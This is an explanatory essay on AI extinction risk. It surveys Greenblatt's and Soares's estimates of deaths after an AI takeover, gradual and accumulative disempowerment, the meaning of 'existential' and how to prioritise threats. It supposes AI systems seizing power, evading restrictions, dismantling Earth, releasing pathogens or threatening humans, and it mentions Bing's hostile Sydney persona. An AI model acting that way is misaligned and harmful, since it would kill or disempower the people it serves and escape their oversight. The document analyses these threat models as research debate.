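Scientists often use simplified models to study things they cannot safely try. In *Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what such a model would have to contain to study the risk of human extinction from AI. They start from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their extreme version is the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it far enough. They take no position on whether this hypothesis is true.

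Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with the example of a rocket. Alice has pointed it straight at the Moon and expects it to arrive. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot settle the argument, however precisely it describes the rocket, because Bob's objection depends on the Moon's motion. Kovarik and colleagues then identify what a model must include to evaluate each step of a common argument that AI would cause extinction.

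| Step in the argument | What a model has to include |
|---|---|
| People cannot specify exactly what they value | Ideas such as "harm" that are not built in; an AI with two buttons marked "help" and "harm" is no use |
| An AI with a slightly wrong goal gains by taking its surroundings apart for resources | A world in which it can dismantle almost anything |
| Enough disruption kills everyone, because people depend on their bodies and environment | An outcome that represents human extinction |
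| A powerful enough AI gets round any restriction | At least one way to do so: agents it can influence, copies of itself, restrictions within its reach, or effects its designers did not foresee |

The model must also be an honest attempt to describe reality. If researchers want a proof, experts must be able to work out the AI's best strategy for a given goal. They can do this for some kinds of poker and for many toy problems, but these lack most of what the table requires. The real world contains all of it but is far too complicated to solve. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model rich enough to test the argument would be too complex to analyse, and experiments with ever more powerful AI would increase the risk they were meant to measure.

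Chess is a poor model by these standards. Kovarik and colleagues use it as an example of a model that fails when treated as a picture of war between two kingdoms. The players cannot dismantle the board or change the rules, and no position represents extinction. Stockfish's record therefore supports the first two steps of the argument from a stronger opponent but has almost no bearing on the third. The same standards apply to sceptics. A simulation in which an AI stays harmless proves little if the AI had no means of doing harm.

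The difficulty of modelling the danger is not evidence that it is real, because many false ideas are also hard to model. The hypothesis concerns an AI that can pursue its goal without limit, which Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge may be impossible, and it leaves open how capable an AI would have to be for the argument to apply. They suggest dividing the question into smaller ones that are easier to model. For example, engineers could work out how long a data centre and its power supply would keep running after the staff left. They could do this without a superintelligence, and the answer would apply to every scenario in which an AI must outlast the people who maintain it.

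## Whether an AI takeover would kill everyone

People disagree about whether an AI could take over. A separate question is the probability that everyone would die if one did, written P(E|takeover). Yudkowsky and Soares think it is close to one. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about a quarter in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Both sides expect an AI with total power and no interest in people to kill everyone, so they mostly disagree about whether the AI would have some slight reason to spare us.

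### The case for near-certainty

Soares set out the argument in a 2023 LessWrong post, *But why would the AI kill us?* It concerns an AI that is completely indifferent to humans and all other sentient life. Such an AI has no wish to hurt anyone, but people are, in a phrase Soares quotes from Yudkowsky, "made of atoms which it can use for something else".

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials. An AI could use plants and animals as fuel. The Sun is a far larger source of energy, and an AI might surround it with solar collectors (a *Dyson sphere*), which would leave the Earth dark and frozen. People often reply that the AI could leave us alone and mine asteroids, since the rest of the solar system holds so much more. Soares answers that an indifferent AI would do both, as long as the Earth's living things yielded more energy than it used to collect them. Christiano,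 commenting on the post, thought the simpler and more important danger was that industry growing at full speed would ruin the climate as a by-product.

People might also be a threat, because a species that has built one superintelligence could build another. Soares thinks that killing everyone would be easier than watching them forever. This part of the argument is weaker. One commenter pointed out that several AI guards for every living person would take few resources compared with feeding that person. Another suggested that the AI could destroy modern technology instead, since eight billion "cavemen" would not build a rival any time soon. Most people would probably die without modern supply chains, but some would survive.

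Being useful would not save people either. The number of horses fell steeply once people had cars, and many of the remaining horses are alive because somebody likes them. Soares expects an advanced AI to be able to turn people's atoms into better workers. Yudkowsky and Soares write more generally in *Resources for Chapter 5* that, for almost any problem, human beings are not the most efficient solution.

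This argument is strong for an AI that is truly indifferent to people. After commenters objected, Soares added that limit to the top of the post and acknowledged that the argument alone does not show that AI will probably kill us all. That conclusion also requires that AI be unlikely to care about people even slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares are very confident of this. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", though they add that their book's title does not express complete certainty. They compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, when a brilliant doctor might just conceivably save them.

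### What it would cost to let people live

Greenblatt accepts that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill them, but argues that it would give up very little by keeping them alive. It would mainly lose time, because it would have to build shelters and move people into them before its industry made the Earth uninhabitable. Greenblatt guesses that this would delay its expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. Delay would matter to an AI that planned to spread through space, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are constantly moving out of reach. But a month is a tiny part of the billions of years available, and Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually obtain.

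Preserving the Earth as well would take more of the AI's resources, though probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer simulations, known as *uploads*, would take the least, perhaps a trillionth. An AI with a slight wish to keep people alive might therefore save them without preserving the oceans.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar argument in a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). (Longtermists give great weight to the very distant future.) MacAskill estimates that sustaining today's civilisation would take about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources. If there were many AIs, only a tiny fraction of them would need to care a tiny amount about humans.

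Yudkowsky objects that nobody gives things away merely because they can easily spare them. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he calculates that an AI leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere for the Earth's sunlight would give up about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's energy. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. Christiano, by contrast, notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend much more than that on all sorts of causes, including the good treatment of fictional characters. Both comparisons are sound, because people refuse small sums to strangers but spend larger ones on things they care about only a little. The small size of the sacrifice therefore helps humans only if the AI cares about their survival.

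Greenblatt describes cases in which a slight motive would still not be enough. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay would lose it far more than a millionth of what it wanted, although such an AI would also gain less from a takeover and be more willing to make a deal with people. Several AIs might be racing one another and unable to agree on a pause. Or the AI might never get round to acting on the motive, as human organisations rarely get round to tiny, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work.

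### How Greenblatt reaches 25%

Greenblatt does not count it as a takeover if AIs gain power through honest trade with people. He counts the outcome as extinction if every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. His definition of death includes changing someone into an extremely different person without their informed consent, but excludes uploading someone who would accept it on reflection. His figure is therefore not quite the chance that every human body dies.

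Greenblatt first considers deaths from industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive fails. So in about 70% of takeovers (0.85 × 0.80), the AI has a slight motive and it works. He adjusts this slightly because the AI might care about people a good deal, or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

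A slight motive to spare people would do little to prevent the other two causes of death. First, the AI might want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, perhaps because training on so much data about people gave it strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely. Second, the AI might kill people to take power or keep it.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
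|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, including in the cases of extinction |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the cases of extinction |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |

Because the 5% applies only to the 85% of takeovers in which expansion leaves survivors, the chance of extinction is

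0.15 + 0.04 + 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.23

which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of humanity killed is then

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half. On today's population that is around four billion people, so Greenblatt expects a takeover to be deadlier than any war or plague in history, even though he thinks it would probably leave survivors.

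These numbers are judgements. Forecasters like to start from a *reference class*, a group of similar past events, but *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) acknowledges that superhuman AI is "in a real sense unprecedented", though it collects some partial analogies. Greenblatt calls *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* low-effort and its subject very speculative. In 2023, commenting on Soares's post, he gave numbers that imply a one in three chance of extinction, and he later lowered them. Then, in the comments on the *Notes*, he raised the chance that expansion kills most people from 25% to about 35%, and apparently the chance that it causes extinction from 15% to about 25%. With the other parts unchanged, the total chance of extinction would be back at about a third. He made the change because he had thought about the question further and was unsure what should count as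 extinction.

### Figures that answer different questions

Other people's estimates look comparable but depend on different conditions. Christiano gave one in his comment on Soares's post, MacAskill gave one in the discussion of Hutchinson's post, and Scott Alexander gave one in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. John Clark Levin wrote a reply to Greenblatt on LessWrong in 2026.

| Who | Estimate | Condition |
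|---|---|---|
| Christiano | About a 50% chance of billions of deaths | AI takes over |
| Greenblatt | 25% chance of extinction; half of humanity dies on average | Misaligned AIs seize effectively all power |
| Levin | About 89% of humanity dies on average | AI takes over |
| MacAskill | More than a 50% chance, and maybe 80% or more, that the species continues past 2100 | AI disempowers humanity |
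| Alexander | 20% chance that the AI wants to eliminate humanity | People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to |

Christiano's 50% includes outcomes in which billions die and billions survive, so it is not a chance of extinction. MacAskill's condition includes futures in which people lose power peacefully and are content with the result, so his estimate should be more optimistic than one for a violent seizure of power. Alexander's condition does not require a takeover, because a friendly AI that could defeat humanity but never tried would satisfy it.

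Levin's 89% needs some unpacking. Levin gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or keeps a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These are overall chances, which include futures without a takeover. The 89% follows if none of the futures in the 63% is a takeover and if the middle group loses about half of humanity on average:

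(0.29 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 0.89

But an AI might take over while killing almost no one. If even a tenth of the futures in which few people die involved such a takeover, the figure would drop to about 76%.

Levin mainly argues that an AI takeover would kill either very few people or nearly everyone. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only some of the passengers. Similarly, Levin thinks that few combinations of an AI's abilities and intentions would kill only half of humanity. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would also fight back, and would either win early or provoke the AI into exterminating them. Hospitals, armies and power grids tend to hold until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths rise very sharply. Levin adds that an AI might not be rational enough to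 notice that sparing people would take few resources, since today's models often seem deluded or malicious when they defy their users.

The comparison with airliners is not very convincing, because people are spread across the world rather than together in one aeroplane, and epidemics and famines have often killed an intermediate share of a population. Levin's point about resistance is better, but it applies while people can still resist, and the AIs in Greenblatt's definition already hold effectively all power.

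Linch, a commenter on Hutchinson's post, also finds a death toll below 5% or above 95% more plausible than one of about 35%. But Greenblatt's 35% is an average, which could result if about a third of the takeovers without extinction killed nearly everyone and the rest killed almost nobody. A death toll above 95% would also not necessarily mean extinction.

### Where a slight motive would come from

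Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on the 85% chance he gives an AI of having a slight motive to spare people. With that figure, and before his small adjustments, expansion threatens people in 32% of takeovers. If the chance of a motive were 50%, expansion would threaten them in 60%. One reader of the notes agrees with Greenblatt about how much an AI would give up by sparing people, but could not put the chance of a motive above 10% to 15%, which would raise the danger to around 90%.

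Training might give an AI a motive to spare people. Greenblatt thinks ordinary commercial development is reasonably likely to give an AI some small respect for the wishes of existing beings, as most people have. A commenter asked Soares why language models that already seem to care about people were not evidence of this. Soares replied that a model's skill at predicting how a caring person sounds is little evidence of whether the model cares. That is true, but it does not show that the model is indifferent. Christiano knows of no convincing account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would not care at all.

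In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would have to care in exactly the right way for humans to fare well. People who love nature would still eliminate mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that was fond of people might likewise want to change them. It might grant every human wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or it might count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. Some of these futures would leave humans alive, perhaps miserably, so they are better evidence that survival could go badly than that everyone would die.

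People also disagree about what it would mean for an AI to care slightly about humans. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one critic imagined someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. That person would spend all their fruit money on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, but still give up the people for an extra galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that sets aside a small share of its resources for humans however rich it becomes. He added that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His critics doubt that this human trait would survive in a much more advanced mind. Nobody has shown which kind of caring, if either, training would produce. Slight caring would lead an AI to give up a billionth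 of the universe to keep humans alive only if it is the kind Greenblatt describes.

Greenblatt places somewhat more hope in trade than in kindness, guessing a split of 60% to 40%. Aliens that the AI met later might reward it for having kept humans alive. The AI might also bargain with beings it could never contact, with each side doing what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. This is known as *acausal trade*. Soares has dismissed one theory of this sort as "mumbojumbo", though he finds it plausible that an AI would save scans of our brains to sell to aliens. Greenblatt's argument requires only a few willing buyers, because sparing people would take so few of the AI's resources. But there is no evidence that any such buyers exist, and other commenters pointed out that a buyer might prefer humans in storage or in a zoo.

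### Rival AIs and weaker AIs

Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI in sole control would lose almost nothing by spending a few days protecting people. If several AIs were at war, those few days could decide the winner, so even an AI that would rather spare people might strip the Earth of resources. Soares does not particularly expect such long struggles, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage. Another commenter argued that rival AIs might make peace, divide the universe among themselves and leave humanity out.

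The more AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one cares about people, as MacAskill hopes. But it is also more likely that at least one would benefit from killing huge numbers of people, for instance with a pandemic.

A weaker AI might kill more people than a stronger one. An AI far beyond human ability could perhaps disarm everyone without a fight, while one that was only slightly ahead would have to guard against missiles, sabotage and competing AIs. Releasing an engineered virus might be the weaker AI's safest course. Christiano adds that it might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threat.

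Greenblatt thinks that a takeover could kill most people or almost no one. He observes that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, partly because restraint often serves the plotters. Critics replied that plotters want a population to rule, while an AI with robots would not need one. Greenblatt's better argument is that an AI steadily gaining power would have little reason to risk a massacre, which could provoke a much stronger response. Killing 90% of people also may not improve its chances more than killing 30%.

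One commenter suggested that an AI might start a nuclear war and rebuild with whatever robots survived. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity. Xia and colleagues estimated more than five billion deaths, so that guess may be far too low, but neither figure amounts to extinction.

An AI weak enough to be threatened by humans would have a reason to kill many of them, but it would also find it harder to kill everyone, because it might still depend on human workers and be unable to reach every refuge. By the time it had its own industry and could hunt down the survivors, they would be much less of a threat, so even a slight motive to spare them might be enough to prevent extinction.

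## Permanent loss without mass death

A disaster's death toll does not determine whether humanity recovers from it. If an epidemic killed four billion people but spared enough farmers, engineers and officials, the survivors could rebuild within a century. AI systems that irreversibly took over every important decision would cause a permanent loss even if they hurt no one.

*Recoverability* is humanity's ability to keep or regain what a threat scenario would destroy. It is separate from how realistic or lethal the scenario is, except that extinction leaves nobody to recover. It also differs from duration. In the year 700, more than two centuries after the western Roman Empire fell, the city of Rome had lost most of its people, and an observer might have thought the decline permanent, but the city eventually recovered.

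### What each kind of loss requires

The three permanent losses that Sienicki and Sienicki count in their formula each require a different explanation.

| Outcome | What it means | What a prediction must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No human being is alive | Why no group survives anywhere |
| Irreversible collapse | People survive but can never again sustain a civilisation | Why the survivors could never reorganise and rebuild |
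| Permanent disempowerment | People survive, perhaps in comfort, without meaningful influence over the future | Why people lose their influence, and why no realistic way of regaining it remains |

Even the boundaries of extinction are unclear. If the last generation cannot have children, humanity is not yet extinct, and its remaining technology might still save it. Some writers also include civilisations that humanity's descendants or other successors carry on, so for them the end of the species need not end everything people value. Sienicki and Sienicki count extinction as existential because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects.

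To recover from a collapse, survivors would need only enough knowledge, organisation and resources for a viable civilisation of some kind, not necessarily one with today's governments or technology. Two disasters with the same death toll could therefore have very different consequences if one also destroyed the means of rebuilding.

Disempowerment is the hardest of the three to recognise, because people hand decisions to others all the time. People can keep their influence without supervising every decision, but they need a practical way to challenge decisions and change the aims behind them. A legal right may not be enough. For example, a hospital's right to switch off the AI that runs its wards is of little use if none of the staff remember how to run them without it.

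For both collapse and disempowerment, the difficulty is showing that the loss is permanent. Neither a failure to recover by some date nor a low estimated chance of recovery proves this. Two papers from 2026 try to identify when dependence on AI would become irreversible. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models a society that loses skills because AI exercises them instead. Recovery takes longer when people have less capacity left for relearning. It takes 28 units of the model's time at a capacity of 0.25 and about 78 at 0.01. The paper calls dependence "practically irreversible" when an institution's capacity is very small, but in these results the society still recovers even at 0.01.

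*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would divert so much money from highly efficient AI systems that institutions would have no rational reason to attempt it. This explains why one government might not pay for the rebuilding, but a later government with other priorities might pay for it. The case for permanence would be stronger if something actively prevented recovery, such as a security system that could detect and stop every attempt.

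### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system plotting against them. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present because people influence them, both deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and simply by being needed. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever managed without human labour and thought.

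In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and for more than a century about 60% of national output has gone to labour. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because they can do useful work. If AI could do nearly all of that work better and more cheaply, firms that kept human workers, or insisted on close human oversight, would lose business to firms that did not. People would also have less reason to learn skills they expected AI to take over, leaving them even less able to compete. As wages fell, businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

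Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines would need its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues note that states funded by oil revenue tend to respond less to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

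Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. An ideology that AI systems created and spread among themselves would not need healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example that did little harm. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

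One of these systems may not be able to correct another. If a government taxed the AI companies to pay everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on their taxes, so the state would gain power over them. The companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying against the tax. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that nobody is in charge of humanity as a whole, so it could lose control through a great many local decisions to delegate, each sensible by itself.

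Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but control a dwindling share of the economy, while AI systems direct the rest towards purposes unrelated to human needs. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to obtain necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues consider both a catastrophe, even if the first never lowers anyone's standard of living, because humanity would lose the ability to use the world's resources for its own ends. They think the second could lead to extinction.

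The weakest part of the argument is the step from most people losing power to everyone losing it. Companies run by AI would still have human owners, who would presumably want to spend the profits and would not let themselves starve. The result might be a tiny group of extremely powerful people. A defender of the argument can reply that many shareholders already know little about what their companies do, and that an owner who interfered with a faster and better-informed AI would fall behind competitors. The defender must still explain how the last owners lose control. If they keep it, humanity retains some influence, although nearly every person has none. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition does not settle whether that counts as permanent disempowerment, because it does not specify how influence must be distributed.

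### Small harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden attack by a superintelligence, with an *accumulative* one, in which many lesser harms gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break in through household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might cope with any one of these problems, but together they leave it so fragile that a modest shock can spread from one system to the next and cause the collapse.

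Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares this with a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the early failures did not prompt stricter rules, and the system looked sound until it reached a tipping point. Harm from AI might likewise accumulate without an early accident serious enough to make governments act.

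The comparison supports Kasirzadeh's claim that fragility can build up unnoticed, but not the claim that a collapse would be permanent. The banking system recovered from its last great crisis, and central banks now run stress tests to find weaknesses sooner. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a collapse that could kill a great many people. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, by contrast, the economy might still be growing after people had lost all influence over it.

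Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In Jedlička's view, they include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow or reverse it, such as political movements and changes in public opinion. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. The criticism is fair about the accounts' emphasis but somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect competition and AI surveillance to defeat it. Conflict would not necessarily help either, since a frightened government might automate its police sooner. Jedlička gives a reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but does not show how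 a more turbulent course would end.

### Whether a slow loss can be existential

Some sceptics think that no slow process of this kind could permanently ruin humanity's future. An American company's advertising AI and the Chinese army's AI would have different goals, so their failures would have different effects and probably wouldn't add up to a global catastrophe. Developers would also introduce such systems over many years, giving people time to learn from mistakes. If factories run by AI began using up too much oxygen, people would protest, sue and pass new laws long before anyone suffocated. Isolated peoples would probably survive, as they would in many other disasters.

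The reply to the oxygen example is that it assumes people still control the courts, the press and the government. Once AI systems ran those too, they might settle the question among themselves. Differences among the AI systems' goals would not protect people much either. People have driven many species to extinction while competing with one another and without a common plan, and AI systems might be better than people at making deals.

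Unrelated malfunctions are a poor explanation for a permanent catastrophe, as the sceptics say, but the failures described in *Gradual Disempowerment* are related, because competition pushes every company and government towards replacing people. The survival of isolated peoples would not prevent disempowerment, because they have no influence over the world's economy or governments. The sceptics' best argument is that people would have time to respond. They probably would have years, and the disagreement is over whether they could still act by the time they wanted to.

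Another objection is that people may lose power without this being a disaster. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three meanings of disempowerment and argues that many such losses could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's 2025 forum post about the paper, suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could even be good from an impartial point of view. He gave the example of the aristocracy, which lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, a change few people regret. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, used the same example as a warning in an interview with Wilbin. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to others, and kings who had once held absolute power became figureheads.

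The aristocrats survived, but they lost their power to other people, who went on to share a country and a legal system with them. It is much less certain that people would fare as well under AI. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* predicts that humans would be unlikely to survive for long after AI systems gained control of the future. If so, disempowerment would be a step toward extinction, and the number of deaths in its early years would be a poor measure of how lethal it is.

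### What "existential" covers

The dispute is partly about words. Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Kasirzadeh quotes, covers both the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The second part can apply to a future in which billions of people live well.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which superintelligent AI systems care about humanity just enough to keep it alive and comfortable, but take almost all of the roughly four billion galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could reach. The paper considers this outcome likely if AI development continues on its present course. People may have excellent medicine and a great deal of freedom, but they can never obtain enough matter and energy to grow into anything comparable to the AI systems, and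 in the very distant future their small share will run out.

This could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's standard, because humanity might otherwise have controlled other galaxies. Many people would not call it doom, because they compare the future with the present, when humanity controls no other galaxies. They would be relieved to hear that their grandchildren will be healthy and free. The two groups can agree on every detail of the forecast and still disagree about the label.

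Whether a future counts as a catastrophe also depends on whose potential matters. Bostrom refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include AI. If AI systems filled the galaxies with something worthwhile, that potential would not have been lost. Kasirzadeh's definition refers to humanity instead, so the same future could count as a catastrophe. Vredenburgh would also extend the term to a world in which competition with AI for resources left people alive but with extremely low wellbeing.

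Commenters on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* doubted that the comfortable outcome would be stable. One argued that the AI systems would let humanity die out if they valued people slightly less, and would share real power if they valued people slightly more. The post's author replied that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could also let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. Everyone now alive would be dead, but humanity's extinction might not be final in every sense.

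An invented example shows how much the choice of definition affects the numbers. Ana and Ben have discussed the future of AI at length and agree on these probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 10% |
| People survive in permanent misery | 5% |
| People live comfortably, but AI controls nearly everything for ever | 60% |
| People keep control of their future | 25% |

A journalist asks Ana and Ben for their p(doom). Ana answers 15% because she counts only death and misery, while Ben answers 75% because he counts every permanent and drastic loss of potential. Readers would conclude that Ben is five times as pessimistic, although he and Ana expect the same future.

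The journalist could have avoided the confusion by asking separately for the chance of extinction and the chance of existential catastrophe. Both would have answered 10% for extinction and, using Bostrom's definition, 75% for existential catastrophe. The 65-point difference is the probability they give to futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they might have had. One figure is enough only at the extremes. Someone who puts extinction at 95% must put existential catastrophe at least that high, and someone who puts existential catastrophe at 2% cannot put extinction any higher.

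## How the two criteria are used to set priorities

Governments, companies and charities cannot work on every threat from AI at once. They could begin with the most realistic threats, begin with the most lethal ones, or spend each dollar where it reduces the expected loss most. These rules often lead to different priorities, and each can result in a bad choice.

### Most realistic threats first

People who worry about AI's present harms tend to favour this rule. In a 2023 Guardian article cited in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), an expert called doomsday warnings a distraction from the danger AI already poses. ÓhÉigeartaigh defends the rule on broader grounds, arguing that nuclear war and pandemics are likely and destructive enough to justify prevention, even though it is unclear whether either could cause extinction. A civilisation that avoided them would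 also have more resources and better institutions for dealing with a threat that could cause extinction.

The best argument for the rule is that people can find out whether the work succeeds. A water company that improves its defences against AI agents can count break-ins before and after, but nobody can do the same for takeovers by a superintelligence.

Ranking threats by likelihood alone is misleading when two threats are equally likely but one is far more harmful. Britain's risk register puts a cyberattack on a water company and a pandemic of disease X in the same likelihood band, though over different periods, so a planner who considered only likelihood would treat the two alike.

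### Most lethal threats first

Taken literally, this rule ranks threats by P(E|S), so an AI that steers a huge asteroid into the Earth would rank near the top, however far-fetched the scenario is. A more sensible version would prioritize the work that most reduces the probability of extinction.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argues that, on many theories of value, even a fairly small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb, *maxipok*, that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone, so maxipok isn't strictly about deaths. But it gives weight to a survivable disaster only if the disaster makes an existential catastrophe more likely.

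*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a case in which maxipok gives the wrong answer. Terrorists have biological weapons that create a 1% chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that danger, but its authoritarian control would permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable. If the future is worth 1 without the world government and 0 after extinction, the expected values are

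without the world government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

with the world government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

Maxipok recommends the world government, although the expected value is lower.

Bostrom has suggested, as a possible defence, that many reasonably good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible one, so the 5% loss would disappear in time. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care.

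### The greatest reduction in expected loss

This rule combines likelihood, severity and the difficulty of the work, so it avoids the mistakes above. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, use the economic reasoning behind it. A policymaker should move money to the risk where an extra dollar would achieve more, until an extra dollar would achieve the same against each risk.

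The invented threats A and D show how the rule works. Suppose extinction counts as an extra loss worth F lives, on top of the people it kills. Each threat's expected loss is then its expected deaths plus its probability of extinction multiplied by F:

A: 41 million + 0.00001 × F

D: 7.79 million + 0.0009 × F

and they are equal when

F = (41 million − 7.79 million) / (0.0009 − 0.00001) ≈ 37 billion

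This is roughly 4.5 times the present population. A is the worse threat when F is below this threshold, and D is worse when F is above it. The threshold assumes that A is very unlikely to kill everyone. If A's conditional lethality were 1%, D would not overtake it at any value of F.

Money is sometimes better spent on the lesser threat, because threats differ in *tractability*, which is how much a given effort would reduce them. Suppose F is 100 billion, and $1 billion would cut A's probability by a tenth but D's by only a hundredth, because nobody knows much about how to prevent D.

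| | Threat A | Threat D |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, in lives | 42 million | 97.8 million |
| Share removed by $1 billion | 10% | 1% |
| Expected loss removed, in lives | 4.2 million | 0.98 million |

The money achieves over four times as much against A as against D. With these figures, it would be better spent on D only if F exceeded about 500 billion. If the percentage cut in A's probability were more than 90 times the percentage cut in D's, the money would be better spent on A whatever the value of F, because work on A would then reduce the risk of extinction more, as well as prevent more deaths.

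Alexandrie and Eden give a case where this rule can mislead. They imagine saving lives with bed nets while giving the region enough capital to keep wealth per person constant, for a total of about $45,000 per life. In one economic model, this makes the world's population permanently larger. If 10²⁴ people are expected to live in the future, spending $100 this way would add 275 billion lives, about a thousand times as many as a published estimate for biosecurity. Multiplying by such a large future population also multiplies any error in the model, and Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the result literally because it requires the model to remain correct indefinitely.

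### What F stands for

F mostly represents people who would never be born. The philosopher Derek Parfit explained why they might matter so much in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, while most people think the opposite. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* discusses this passage.

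With today's population, a war that killed 99% of people would leave about 8.1 billion dead, and killing everyone would add only 82 million deaths. But the war's 82 million survivors could have descendants for a very long time, and extinction would prevent all of those lives.

The break-even value of 37 billion is small on this view. If the population stayed at 8.2 billion and people lived for 80 years, about 100 million would be born each year, so 37 billion would be born in about 360 years. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*. At that rate, humanity would last another thousand years on average, so F would be about 100 billion. That is enough to rank D above A before tractability is considered.

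Not everyone accepts a large F. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a study of public attitudes, describes the view that extinction is bad mainly because it would harm people already alive. On that view F is close to zero, and A remains the worse threat.

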